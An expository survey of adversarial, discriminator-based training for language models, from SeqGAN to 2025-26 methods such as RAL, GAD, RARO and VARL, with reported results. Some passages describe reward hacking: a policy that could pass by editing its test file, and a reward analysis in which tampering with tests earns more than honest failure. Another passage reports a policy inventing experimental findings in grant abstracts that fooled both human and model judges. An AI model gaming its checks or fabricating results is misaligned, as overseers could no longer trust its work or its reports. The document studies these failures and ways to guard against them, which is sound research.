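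In its turn, the policy wrote a sentence, and the program estimated a separate reward for each word. The discriminator could judge only whole sentences, so after each word the program had the policy finish the sentence $N$ times and averaged the scores:

$$Q(y_{\le t})=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}D\big(y_{\le t},\,\text{completion}_n\big)$$

The update then weighted each word by its own $Q$. This takes a lot of computation. With 16 completions for every word except the last, a 20-word sentence needs 304 completions. In its turn, the discriminator trained on a mixture of the real sentences and an equal number of new ones written by the policy.

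Yu and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. A second LSTM with random weights, the "oracle", generated 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens each. Because the oracle's probabilities are known, they could also score a policy's output by how improbable each sequence was under the oracle (lower is better). SeqGAN scored 8.74, maximum likelihood 9.04 and random tokens 10.31. In a test on Chinese quatrains, 70 experts judged whether each of 60 poems was written by a person. They attributed SeqGAN's poems to a person 54% of the time, the maximum-likelihood model's 42% and real ones 60%, though the test included only 20 poems of each kind.

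### Where the noise came from

Gradient estimates are correct on average, but any one of them can be far off. $D$ is never negative, so the basic update raises the probability of every sentence the policy samples, and raises it more for good ones. With few samples, which sentences become more likely depends about as much on which were drawn as on how good they are. The $N$ random completions add further noise.

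The reward also changes during training, because the same sentence can earn a different score after each update of the discriminator. Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, blamed much of the instability on this. They also pointed out that early in training nearly every sentence scores close to zero, which leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from. Their method, MaliGAN, divides each sentence's weight by the total for its batch, so a sentence that scores better than the others gets more weight even if all of them are poor. GRPO later used a similar comparison within a group of answers.

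A discriminator can also misjudge text that differs from its training samples. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) trained a discriminator to distinguish human summaries from ones randomly sampled from a model. They then tested it on summaries the same model produced by choosing the most probable word at every step, which is close to how people use such models. The discriminator gave these an average 76% probability of being human, compared with 79% for actual human summaries. A policy trained on these scores would get bad guidance about its most typical output.

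### The quality–diversity test

SeqGAN had several successors besides MaliGAN. *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (2017) introduced LeakGAN, in which the policy receives the discriminator's internal features while it writes. Reported scores, mostly the oracle's grade and BLEU, improved with each new system. BLEU counts how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts.

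Both measures score each sentence separately, so a model that repeats a single good sentence gets an excellent score. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues showed how much this mattered by changing the sampling temperature of an ordinary maximum-likelihood model. Sampling at temperature $\alpha$ raises each next-word probability to the power $1/\alpha$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $\alpha=0.5$, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16. Lower temperatures give safer and more repetitive text, and changing the temperature requires no training.

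On the oracle test, where lower scores are better, the published scores were 8.74 for SeqGAN, 7.04 for LeakGAN and 6.91 for the best adversarial system in the comparison. The maximum-likelihood model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001. The test therefore ranks the maximum-likelihood model first at temperature 0.001, even though it produces practically the same sequence every time at that setting.

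Caccia and colleagues sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gives each model a curve instead of a single point. One model is clearly better than another if its quality is higher at every level of diversity. By this standard, the maximum-likelihood model beat every adversarial system trained by reinforcement learning, on both artificial data and news text. It did so even though the tuning favored the adversarial approach. Caccia and colleagues built their own adversarial system from the best features of earlier ones and tried 300 configurations of it, but only a sixth as many for maximum likelihood.

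The pattern is visible in some of the news results without plotting them. Here BLEU measures quality, and Self-BLEU measures how much a model's sentences overlap with each other, so a lower Self-BLEU means more variety.

| Source of the sentences | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

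LeakGAN is worse than the maximum-likelihood model on both measures. SeqGAN is more varied than the maximum-likelihood model at this temperature, so only the full curves can show which of those two is better. Two of the models in the table score higher than real news on BLEU, which shows a weakness of the metric. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that a simple model that uses only the previous four words scores almost as well as real text on BLEU-5, although its sentences are very poor.

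Quality scores alone were misleading because adversarial training itself reduces variety. Caccia and colleagues saw the policy's entropy drop sharply as soon as the adversarial phase began. Earlier papers had in effect compared a model sampled at low temperature with one sampled at temperature 1 and credited the discriminator with the difference. Maximum likelihood is especially easy to underrate at temperature 1 because it tends to make a limited model spread probability too widely, as in the example of refunds and nonsense replies. Lowering the temperature removes many of the model's worst sentences.

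Other tests gave similar results. When Semeniuta and colleagues tuned adversarial systems on a measure of both quality and variety, the best results came from the lowest learning rate for the policy, which meant doing hardly any adversarial training. One simple version of SeqGAN did get slightly higher human ratings than the language model, 3.49 against 3.37, but it covered less of the variety in real text. In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) measured how well SeqGAN predicted real text before and after its adversarial phase. Its score rose from 1.85 to 1.99 bits per character, where lower is better, so adversarial training had made it a worse language model. This measure favours maximum likelihood, though, because the model is always given the correct preceding text and never has to recover from its own mistakes.

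Those mistakes had been the main argument for using a discriminator, and they should have hurt maximum likelihood most on long text. Caccia and colleagues concluded that they did less harm than the difficulty of adversarial training. In later experiments by Wulfmeier and colleagues, training on the model's own samples barely improved task performance, which fits that conclusion.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues showed that the instability, at least, was curable. Their ScratchGAN skipped maximum-likelihood training entirely and relied on very large batches, a reward for every word and a regularised discriminator. None of 50 runs with different random seeds collapsed. It slightly beat maximum likelihood on one measure of overall meaning, but its perplexity on news was 154, compared with 42. (Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is hesitating between, so lower is better.)

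### Pretrained models on both sides

The networks in these experiments had been trained on only one modest data set. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) used pretrained transformers instead and adapted GAIL to text. The policy was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator was RoBERTa, a model of similar size designed to analyze text rather than generate it.

The discriminator was contrastive, meaning that it compared two answers to the same prompt. It gave a raw score $h$ to the human answer $y_r$ and to the policy's answer $y_g$, and the reward was

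$$r=\frac{e^{h(x,y_g)}}{e^{h(x,y_g)}+e^{h(x,y_r)}}$$

If the human answer scores 2 and the policy's answer scores 1, the reward is 0.27. Anything that shifts both scores equally, such as an odd prompt, does not change the reward.

Wu and colleagues updated the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method from which GRPO takes its clipping. They also mixed human answers into the policy's own samples, 30% at first and fewer later, and gave the human answers a fixed high reward. This works much like adding some SFT to each update.

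There were four tasks. Two involved writing image captions or news sentences with no prompt, and the others were to write a sentence containing three given words (CommonGEN) and to finish a short story (ROCStories). The baseline was the same GPT-2 fine-tuned by maximum likelihood, and the automatic comparison varied the temperature as Caccia and colleagues had recommended. For each task, five crowd workers compared the two models on each of 100 test items:

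| Task | TextGAIL preferred | Baseline preferred | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| News sentences | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| CommonGEN | 60% | 35% | 6% |
| ROCStories | 61% | 23% | 16% |

The difference is significant only on the two tasks with prompts. On these, TextGAIL also produced more varied text, with 10.0% distinct word pairs against 8.7% on CommonGEN, so its advantage there did not come from producing repetitive text. BLEU rose only slightly, from 15.7 to 16.2 on CommonGEN and from 7.4 to 7.8 on ROCStories, and the ROCStories gain is close to the variation between runs.

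Wu and colleagues then removed one component at a time on CommonGEN. The full system had a perplexity of 15. Without PPO, training diverged and perplexity reached 111. Without the human answers, it reached 133. Training also diverged when they applied SeqGAN's original recipe to pretrained models, so pretraining alone was not enough to prevent this. Replacing the contrastive discriminator with an ordinary one lowered BLEU from 16.2 to 13.7, and starting the discriminator from random weights lowered it to 15.1.

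In a further test, given a story and two endings, the pretrained discriminator picked the sensible one 79% of the time, although it had never trained on that task. A discriminator without pretraining scored 51%, no better than guessing. The pretrained discriminator's rewards therefore reflected something about meaning as well as style.

ColdGANs, also from 2020, used pretrained T5 models with 60 million parameters each as the generator and discriminator. Scialom and colleagues sampled from the generator at low temperatures during training, which kept the samples close to its typical output, and trained the discriminator on the same kind of sample. They reported improvements over maximum likelihood training on summarisation, question generation and unprompted text generation.

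### Generative adversarial feedback

By 2023 the usual way to improve an assistant was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed replacing RLHF's reward model with a discriminator that trains alongside the policy, a method called reinforcement learning with generative adversarial feedback (RLGAF). It needs example answers but no human rankings. The policy is not trained directly on the examples, which was meant to keep it from copying confident answers that it has no knowledge to support. Limited hardware kept the team from testing this benefit.

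The main experiment used two versions of Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. RLGAF used 150 or 570 example answers, while SFT used 9,314. Raters graded replies to 30 prompts as good, average or bad, and a coherent reply could count as good even if it was false. Each model's score was the total number of grades it gained or lost across the 30 prompts relative to the untuned model. The RLGAF models scored between −1 and +5, the RLHF models between −5 and +1, and the SFT models between −21 and −2.

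This is weak evidence for RLGAF. A gain of five grades over 30 prompts is small, and SFT left the model worse than no tuning, which suggests a poor baseline. The grades were also unreliable. Human raters gave one RLGAF model +4, while GPT-4 gave it −15 on the same prompts. On 200 new prompts, GPT-4 gave the best RLGAF model +11. Training was also fragile. In an earlier trial with GPT-2, a prompt that produced a readable film review after 10 iterations produced mostly the word "Copyright" after 50.

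### What had changed by 2025

By 2025, researchers could start with a far better policy. Damani and colleagues' model has 7 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as TextGAIL's. Such a model already writes some answers that resemble the demonstrations, so the discriminator's scores can vary enough to guide training from the first round, whereas Che and colleagues' were all near zero. The discriminator can start from an equally capable model, and TextGAIL's story test suggests that much of a discriminator's ability to judge content comes from pretraining.

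Policy-gradient methods had also improved. RLHF and then RLVR had made clipped updates routine, and GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, which removes much of the noise that affected SeqGAN.

The tasks had also changed. Caccia and colleagues tested unprompted writing, where variety matters as much as quality, but most fine-tuning now uses prompts that have better and worse answers. Their result therefore doesn't rule out gains from a discriminator on such prompts, where TextGAIL found its clearest gains. The temperature check still applies, because if a discriminator only makes a model favor likely words more strongly, a lower sampling temperature would do the same.

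## Training on example answers with a co-trained discriminator

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train a capable language model with no reward except a discriminator's score. Most of them address a problem that the early text generators did not have. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an archive of good work usually contains only the finished answers. SFT on such an archive should maximise the probability of the expert's answer $y$, whatever reasoning $z$ leads to it:

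$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\log\sum_z \pi(z,y\mid x)$$

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that this sum is impractical to compute because it runs over every possible reasoning text. In practice, SFT on answers alone trains the model to answer without reasoning first. Training with a discriminator avoids the sum. The model generates its own reasoning, the discriminator scores only the answer, and reinforcement learning makes reasoning that led to high scores more likely.

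### A training step in Reinforced Adversarial Learning

Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the method of Bou and colleagues, applies this idea in its simplest form. The policy and the discriminator are separate models from the open Qwen3 family, and the discriminator can be much the larger of the two. In their multiplication experiment, one training step runs as follows:

1. The policy receives 128 prompts, such as "What is 4271 multiplied by 8036?", and makes eight attempts at each. An attempt consists of some reasoning and then an answer between two markers.
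2. A program strips out the reasoning. If it finds no well-formed answer, the attempt earns zero and never reaches the discriminator, because stray reasoning would reveal which answers came from the policy.
3. The discriminator reads the prompt and the answer and replies with one letter, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The reward is the probability it gives to A.
4. GRPO compares the eight rewards for each prompt and updates the policy on the whole attempt, including the reasoning. A KL penalty keeps the policy near the initial model.
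5. The discriminator trains on the policy's latest answers and the matching references, as an ordinary classifier. The program skips most of these updates while the discriminator's recent accuracy is above 90% (75% in the other experiments), so that it does not get too far ahead of the policy.

The policy itself never trains on a reference answer, whereas TextGAIL mixed human answers into the policy's own samples. Doing the same with a reasoning model would also require human-written reasoning.

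### Three tasks with a hidden answer key

Bou and colleagues first chose tasks whose answers a program can check, but used the verifier only to grade the results. In the first task, a model with 0.6 billion parameters multiplies two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, a 1.7-billion-parameter model receives three or four numbers and a target, and must complete a Python program with an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and reaches the target. GPT-5.5 wrote the reference solutions, and a program discarded the faulty ones. In the third, an 8-billion-parameter model reads a molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes chemical structures as a line of text, and gives its formula. Ethanol, for example, is CCO in SMILES and C2H6O as a formula, so the model has to work out how many hydrogen atoms the notation omits.

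The table shows scores on held-out problems with 95% confidence intervals. "Discriminator × verifier" multiplies the two rewards, as Damani and colleagues do.

| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.005 ± 0.008 | 0.449 ± 0.034 | 0.945 ± 0.016 |
| RLVR | 0.938 ± 0.017 | 0.858 ± 0.024 | 0.679 ± 0.033 |
| Discriminator × verifier | 0.925 ± 0.018 | 0.854 ± 0.024 | 0.776 ± 0.029 |
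| RAL, discriminator the size of the policy | 0.861 ± 0.024 | 0.718 ± 0.031 | 0.773 ± 0.029 |
| RAL, largest discriminator | 0.949 ± 0.016 (4B) | 0.878 ± 0.023 (32B) | 0.816 ± 0.027 (32B) |

With a large enough discriminator, RAL matches RLVR on the two arithmetic tasks, where their intervals overlap. It clearly beats RLVR on chemical formulas, but SFT beats both.

The formula for the best discriminator explains how resemblance can stand in for correctness. Multiplication has one right answer, which the references give with probability 1. If the policy gives it with probability $p$, then

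$$D^*(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+p},\qquad D^*(\text{wrong})=0$$

With $p=0.25$, a right answer gets a reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the factor of 0.8, so the policy receives the same updates as it would from a verifier. Once the policy is always right, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and its accuracy in the experiment did approach 50%.

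A perfect discriminator could therefore at best match RLVR on such a task. RAL probably does better on chemical formulas because its discriminator gives partial credit. A verifier gives a group of eight wrong answers all zeros, so the policy learns nothing from them. The discriminator tended to score answers higher the closer they were to the right one, so it could still rank the eight. Bou and colleagues found that substantially more groups of answers produced a usable comparison under RAL than under RLVR.

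Some features of the experiment favour RAL. RAL trained for longer than RLVR, to give the discriminator time to learn, and each method's score is its best on the held-out problems at any point in training, so the longer run had more chances at a high score. Some discriminators also had help beyond the examples. The Countdown-Code prompt lists the rules for a valid solution, and the multiplication prompt describes the references as exact products. The chemistry prompt contains no such hint, so that task gives the clearest evidence that a discriminator can learn to recognise correct answers from examples, although a 32-billion-parameter model presumably knew some chemistry beforehand.

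The input to the Countdown-Code discriminator also included whether the policy had edited the program's test file, an easy way to cheat. None of the reference answers included such an edit, so an edited test file showed that an answer was generated. Bou and colleagues saw little cheating of this kind.

### Writing that no program can grade

RAL is intended for tasks without a verifier, such as scientific writing. In one experiment, the prompt asked for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, and all 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical. The policy, trained only on the discriminator's scores, learned to write almost exclusively biomedical abstracts. Their variety fell at first, then recovered to about its original level. By contrast, training against a frozen discriminator narrowed the output to a single topic outside biomedicine.

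The harder experiment used grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. A 32-billion-parameter policy wrote each proposal's abstract from its title alone. Its discriminator had 235 billion parameters and learned from about 20,000 real abstracts. The evaluators were five language models and people who had a biomedical PhD or were studying for one. They saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to pick the generated one. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of pairs they got wrong. Guessing would give about 50%.

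| Source of the generated abstract | People fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% ± 9 | 35% ± 8 |
| The same model before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| SFT | – | 4% ± 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% ± 9 | 1% ± 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% ± 8 | 1% ± 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% ± 7 | 0% ± 3 |

The human experts could not tell RAL's abstracts from real ones, but it is less certain how much of this came from training. The untrained model already fooled them 44% of the time, more often than any of the three commercial models did. If that figure has a margin of error similar to that of the trained model's 55%, the increase could be chance. The results from the language models that judged the abstracts are much stronger evidence that training worked, since these judges were fooled at most 4% of the time before training and 35% after. They still did better than guessing, so the abstracts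 kept some detectable differences that the human experts missed.

Bou and colleagues also read a sample of the abstracts and found that later ones were more coherently argued, with hypotheses motivated by preliminary findings and experiments designed to test them. The policy invented these preliminary findings. One abstract, about a treatment for kidney injury, reports that the applicants' nanomedicine outperformed a leading experimental drug in mice, but the policy had seen only a title, and no such study was behind the claim. Another reports the discovery of a protein that keeps blood stem cells young. Both abstracts fooled all five language models and most of the human experts.

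This follows from the reward, because real grant abstracts cite preliminary results, so citing some makes an abstract look real, and the discriminator cannot check whether the experiments took place. The policy is rewarded for resembling true documents, whether or not what it writes is true. Bou and colleagues propose giving actual research results to both the policy and the discriminator. The discriminator could then learn that real abstracts agree with the results they report.

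### Imitating a closed model

Many demonstrations come from a stronger language model, called the teacher, and training a student model on them is called distillation. When the teacher is open, the student can learn from the probability the teacher gives to each token. Providers of closed models often return only text, so the student is usually trained with SFT on the teacher's answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, instead trained a discriminator to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. They call the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

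The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a score $h$. It trains on pairs consisting of the teacher's answer $y_T$ and the student's answer $y_S$ to the same prompt, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(h(x,y_T)-h(x,y_S)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the teacher's answer scores well above the student's. Reward models in RLHF train on the same kind of loss. The student's reward is simply its score $h$.

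*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the discriminator's best possible score is $\log(\rho/\pi)$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\rho$ is now the teacher's distribution. GRPO removes the constant, so GAD in effect uses the log-ratio reward, which favours doing a few things well over covering everything the teacher does. Ye and colleagues showed this in a small simulation where the teacher's distribution had several peaks and the student could represent only one. SFT spread the student's probability across all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on ones the student could reach. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues also improved GAD by 1 to 2 percentage points by keeping old student answers in the discriminator's training.

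The main experiments used 200,000 chat prompts with answers from GPT-5-Chat. The student and discriminator first had one round of ordinary training on the teacher's answers, followed by two rounds of co-training. GPT-4o then graded the results against its own answers. For the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, the scores on 500 held-out prompts were:

| Model | GPT-4o score | Average length in tokens |
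|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 50.0 | 322 |
| Student after SFT | 50.6 | 319 |
| Student after GAD | 52.1 | 439 |
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 329 |

Ye and colleagues describe the student as comparable to its teacher on this evaluation, but even the untrained student was only 1.7 points behind the teacher. GAD's answers are also a third longer than the teacher's, and language models that grade answers often favour longer ones. Ye and colleagues chose the version of each model with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were not too long, and this selection may inflate the result further.

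The advantage over SFT is better supported. GAD scored higher than SFT for all five students tested with this teacher, on this test set and three others. On the other three, the 14-billion-parameter student scored the same or slightly lower after SFT, but 1.3 to 1.7 points higher after GAD. Human raters preferred GAD's answers to those of the SFT and undistilled models more than half the time in almost all comparisons, and preferred the other model's answers less than 30% of the time. The SFT student shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD student did but still scored lower, so it had copied more of the teacher's wording without learning as much of whatever qualities raised GPT-4o's scores.

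GAD did much worse in a test by other researchers on competition mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student with GPT-5.2-chat as its teacher. GAD added only 2 to 7 percentage points on four sets of problems, while three other methods that also used only the teacher's text added 18 to 41. Those methods had the teacher grade the student's attempts during training, which gives much more information than a fixed set of answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that their student started so far from the teacher that the discriminator could easily tell them apart, so its scores hardly differed between the student's attempts.

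### Comparing answers in pairs

GAD's discriminator trains on pairs but scores each answer separately. Cai and colleagues' method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), shows the discriminator the expert's answer and the policy's side by side. The discriminator writes out its reasoning, then picks one answer as the expert's or declares a tie. A single language model acts as both policy and discriminator, with different prompts, and GRPO trains it in both roles.

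The rewards for ties keep training steady. In the mathematics experiments, the discriminator receives 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0 for choosing wrongly and 0.55 for declaring a tie. Guessing would yield 0.5 on average, so the discriminator does better to declare a tie whenever its confidence is below 55%. The policy receives 1 if the discriminator mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0 if the discriminator chooses correctly and 0.6 for a tie. As the policy approaches the expert, it therefore receives a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. After about 150 training steps, the discriminator declared a tie in roughly 70% of comparisons.

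Cai and colleagues tested RARO on a version of Countdown in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 2.0% of the puzzles before training, 40.7% after SFT, 54.4% after RARO and 57.7% after RLVR. The RARO model tried one combination after another in its reasoning and rejected those that did not make 24. Allowing it twice as much reasoning at test time raised its score to 61.3%, while the SFT model did not improve with more reasoning.

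On DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems, the gap to RLVR was larger:

| Accuracy on DeepMath | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.6% | 39.4% | 44.2% |
| SFT | 35.7% | 39.0% | 42.3% |
| RARO | 41.3% | 49.1% | 57.5% |
| RLVR | 50.9% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

SFT on bare answers slightly lowered the scores of the two larger models, probably because it discouraged them from working through the problems. Cai and colleagues also had the original model write reasoning for each expert answer, then trained on both the reasoning and the answers. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 48.6%, well below RARO, and the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than it had before this training.

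The pairwise design makes such problems easier for the discriminator because it can see the expert's answer. It can recognise a correct answer as a match without solving the problem, much as a verifier with an answer key does. But its rewards are less exact than a verifier's. An answer that it recognises as a match gets a reward of 0.6, so a wrong answer that fools it more than 60% of the time gets a higher average reward than a right one. This may account for part of the gap to RLVR.

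RARO's third task was poetry, which has no answer key. The demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, each with a prompt that GPT-5 wrote. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to the published one 25.0% of the time after RARO, compared with 5.9% after SFT. GPT-5 was the only judge, so these results may partly reflect its own preferences, and the scores rose and fell during training.

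Removing any one part of RARO lowered accuracy on DeepMath. The full method reached 41.3% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell to 35.9% when the discriminator gave verdicts without reasoning, because it then declared a tie every time. It was 36.9% when the discriminator judged one answer at a time and 38.6% without the tie option. Using separate models for the two roles gave 39.4%, so sharing one model saved memory with no apparent loss of quality.

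The discriminator is also useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each problem and the discriminator chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

### A separate discriminator for each audience

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a discriminator small enough for a person to read. Their method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers: its length, the shares of several topics, and ratings from 1 to 10 that another language model gives for helpfulness and harmlessness. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all, to estimate the probability that the response is a demonstration. The reward is the logarithm of this probability.

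PARED fits one classifier for adult users and another for children, and uses both to train a single policy, whose prompt states the audience. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for each audience, and the policy was a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's responses with the original model's. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model, excluding ties.

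| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| PARED from the original model | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| PARED after SFT | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward, after SFT | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |

PARED alone did worse than SFT, but PARED after SFT did best for both audiences. Maximising the two ratings after SFT made the model worse than SFT alone, so the classifier's way of weighing features against the demonstrations helped here. With Gemma 3 as the policy model instead, maximising the ratings after SFT won 75.9% of comparisons, while PARED after SFT won 61.8%. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED beat SFT even on its own, winning 64.6% of comparisons while SFT won 57.9%.

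Because the classifier is readable, Wiliński and colleagues could see why one version failed. Its classifier, fitted once and then frozen, gave a large positive weight to length, so the policy increased its average response from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Its win rate after SFT was only 58.1%. Refitting the classifier during training kept responses near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% in the table. Removing length from the features worked almost as well after SFT. When PARED started from the original model instead, removing length raised its win rate to 84.6%, above SFT's 79.0%. Someone has to choose the features, and here that choice affected the win rate more than whether SFT came first.

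It is less clear that these gains come from closer imitation. By PARED's own measure, which uses the eight features, the distance between the model's responses and the demonstrations fell by 69% when training began from the original model. The distance grew when training began from the SFT model, even though Gemini preferred that model's responses most often.

### Discriminator size, training time and plain SFT

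Enlarging the discriminator improved RAL on all three tasks with an answer key. The effect was largest on Countdown-Code, where small discriminators stopped helping the policy after a while or made it worse. Training with a 14-billion-parameter discriminator came close to RLVR's performance there, and training with a 32-billion-parameter one exceeded it. Ye and colleagues found no such benefit in GAD. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and going from 7 to 14 billion lowered a larger student's score from 50.8 to 50.5.

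The tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. Countdown-Code needs a capable discriminator, because one that can't check an arithmetic expression can't reward a correct one. Telling a small student model's chat replies from GPT-5-Chat's may require much less ability, so a larger discriminator might separate them perfectly by some superficial feature that all the student's replies share. The remaining differences among those replies' scores would carry little information, but GRPO rescales them to a standard size regardless, so the student would learn from noise. RAL reduces this risk by skipping discriminator updates while the discriminator's accuracy is high, which may be why it could use much larger discriminators.

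A discriminator's ability can also come from reasoning, not just size. RAL's discriminators answer with a single letter and no reasoning, while RARO's are small but reason before they answer, and lose most of their value when they don't. Reasoning makes every verdict slower. A large discriminator needs more memory, but it processes each answer only once and isn't needed after training unless a developer wants to rank answers with it.

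Co-training also takes longer than training with a verifier, because the policy's reward is only as good as what the discriminator has learned so far. On multiplication, RAL with the larger discriminators was still slightly behind RLVR after 2,000 steps and caught up by 3,000. On Countdown-Code, RAL with the 32-billion-parameter discriminator needed about 4,000 steps to overtake RLVR. RARO needed more steps than RLVR to reach a similar level on its own version of Countdown, and each step took 15% longer there and 32% longer on DeepMath. Extra time helps only if the discriminator is capable enough, which the small ones on Countdown-Code were not.

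A developer with a set of good answers should try SFT first, since it takes less computation and sometimes works better. On chemical formulas, SFT scored 0.945 and RAL scored 0.816 with the same training examples. Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less for that task, and the SFT model did answer without any. Answering without reasoning also explains why SFT failed at multiplication, where a very small model had to produce an eight-digit product without working it out. In terms of imitation theory, a model can represent an expert at multiplication if it reasons first, but not if it answers at once. The case for a discriminator is therefore strongest when good answers depend on reasoning that the examples do not include. When SFT works but leaves room for improvement, training with a discriminator can start from the SFT model, as in GAD and in PARED's best runs.

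## Combining a discriminator with correctness checks and other rewards

Bou and colleagues withheld the verifier to test whether a discriminator could replace it. A developer who has a verifier will normally want to use it, and can add a discriminator for qualities the verifier doesn't check, such as whether a reply reads like one from a good agent.

### Multiplying the two rewards

Damani and colleagues developed a method of this kind called VARL, short for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. Its reward is a product:

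$$r(x,y)=v(x,y)\,D(\phi(y),x)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. The feature map $\phi$ selects or summarises the part of the answer that the discriminator receives.

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, no matter how human it looks, so the average reward is the share of answers that pass multiplied by the average $D$ among those that pass. Giving wrong answers 0 only makes sense if the discriminator's part of the reward is never negative. With the log-ratio reward, a correct answer with $D=0.3$ would get $\log(0.3/0.7)=-0.85$, and the policy would do better by answering incorrectly. VARL avoids this by using $D$ itself, which always lies between 0 and 1.

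Adding the two rewards would have a different effect. Suppose a model can pass by tampering with the tests, and the discriminator easily recognises answers that do this:

| Answer | $v$ | $D$ | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tampered tests | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

Adding the rewards makes tampering earn twice as much as an honest failure, so a model that rarely solves the problem learns to tamper. Tampering earns almost nothing if the rewards are multiplied instead. Standard GRPO would undo this protection because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of seven honest failures and one tampered answer, the tampered answer would get an advantage of 2.65, the same as if its reward were 1. Damani and colleagues left out the division, which makes the advantage 0.0175.

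Replacing the product with the sum hardly changed bug-fixing results but made results much worse on a task with a flawed verifier. The product also has no weight to tune.

Multiplying the rewards should make little difference when a problem has only one right answer, because every correct answer in a group is the same text and gets the same score. As expected, training with the product scored about the same as training with the verifier alone on Bou and colleagues' multiplication task. Training with the product did better on chemical formulas, which this reasoning does not explain. Variation between training runs may account for some of that gap.

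### What the discriminator reads

Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator only on answers that passed the verifier, because its scores for failed answers never affect the policy. If it also trained on failed answers, it could separate the policy's answers from the demonstrations by detecting mistakes, which the verifier already does, and it would learn less about how correct answers differ in style.

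The feature map determines which differences between the policy's outputs and the human demonstrations the discriminator can use. For bug fixes, it only removes the policy's reasoning, because the human demonstrations contain none. For stories, it replaces the text with a description by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which covers plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in at most three sentences each. When the discriminator read the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories then swung between long and short and received lower verifier scores. Using descriptions prevents this, but it also limits imitation to the qualities they mention.

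### Bug fixes, stories and a flawed verifier

The bug-fixing experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and programs from coding competitions. VARL raised accuracy on 500 test programs from 50% to 65%, about the same as RLVR. RLVR rewrote whole programs, while VARL's edits, measured by tokens inserted or deleted, were about as large as the human ones. Edit size is an easy aspect of style to learn here because the discriminator received the faulty program alongside each fix. The experiment provides less evidence about qualities such as readability.

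The second experiment started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 25,000 highly rated stories from an online writing forum. No program can verify a story, so Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite served as the verifier. It compared each generated story with a human one written for the same prompt, and passed the generated story if it preferred it. GPT-5.5 made the comparisons in the final test, with different instructions, so the result was less likely to reflect tricks that worked only on Gemini. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, where 50% would mean equal quality.

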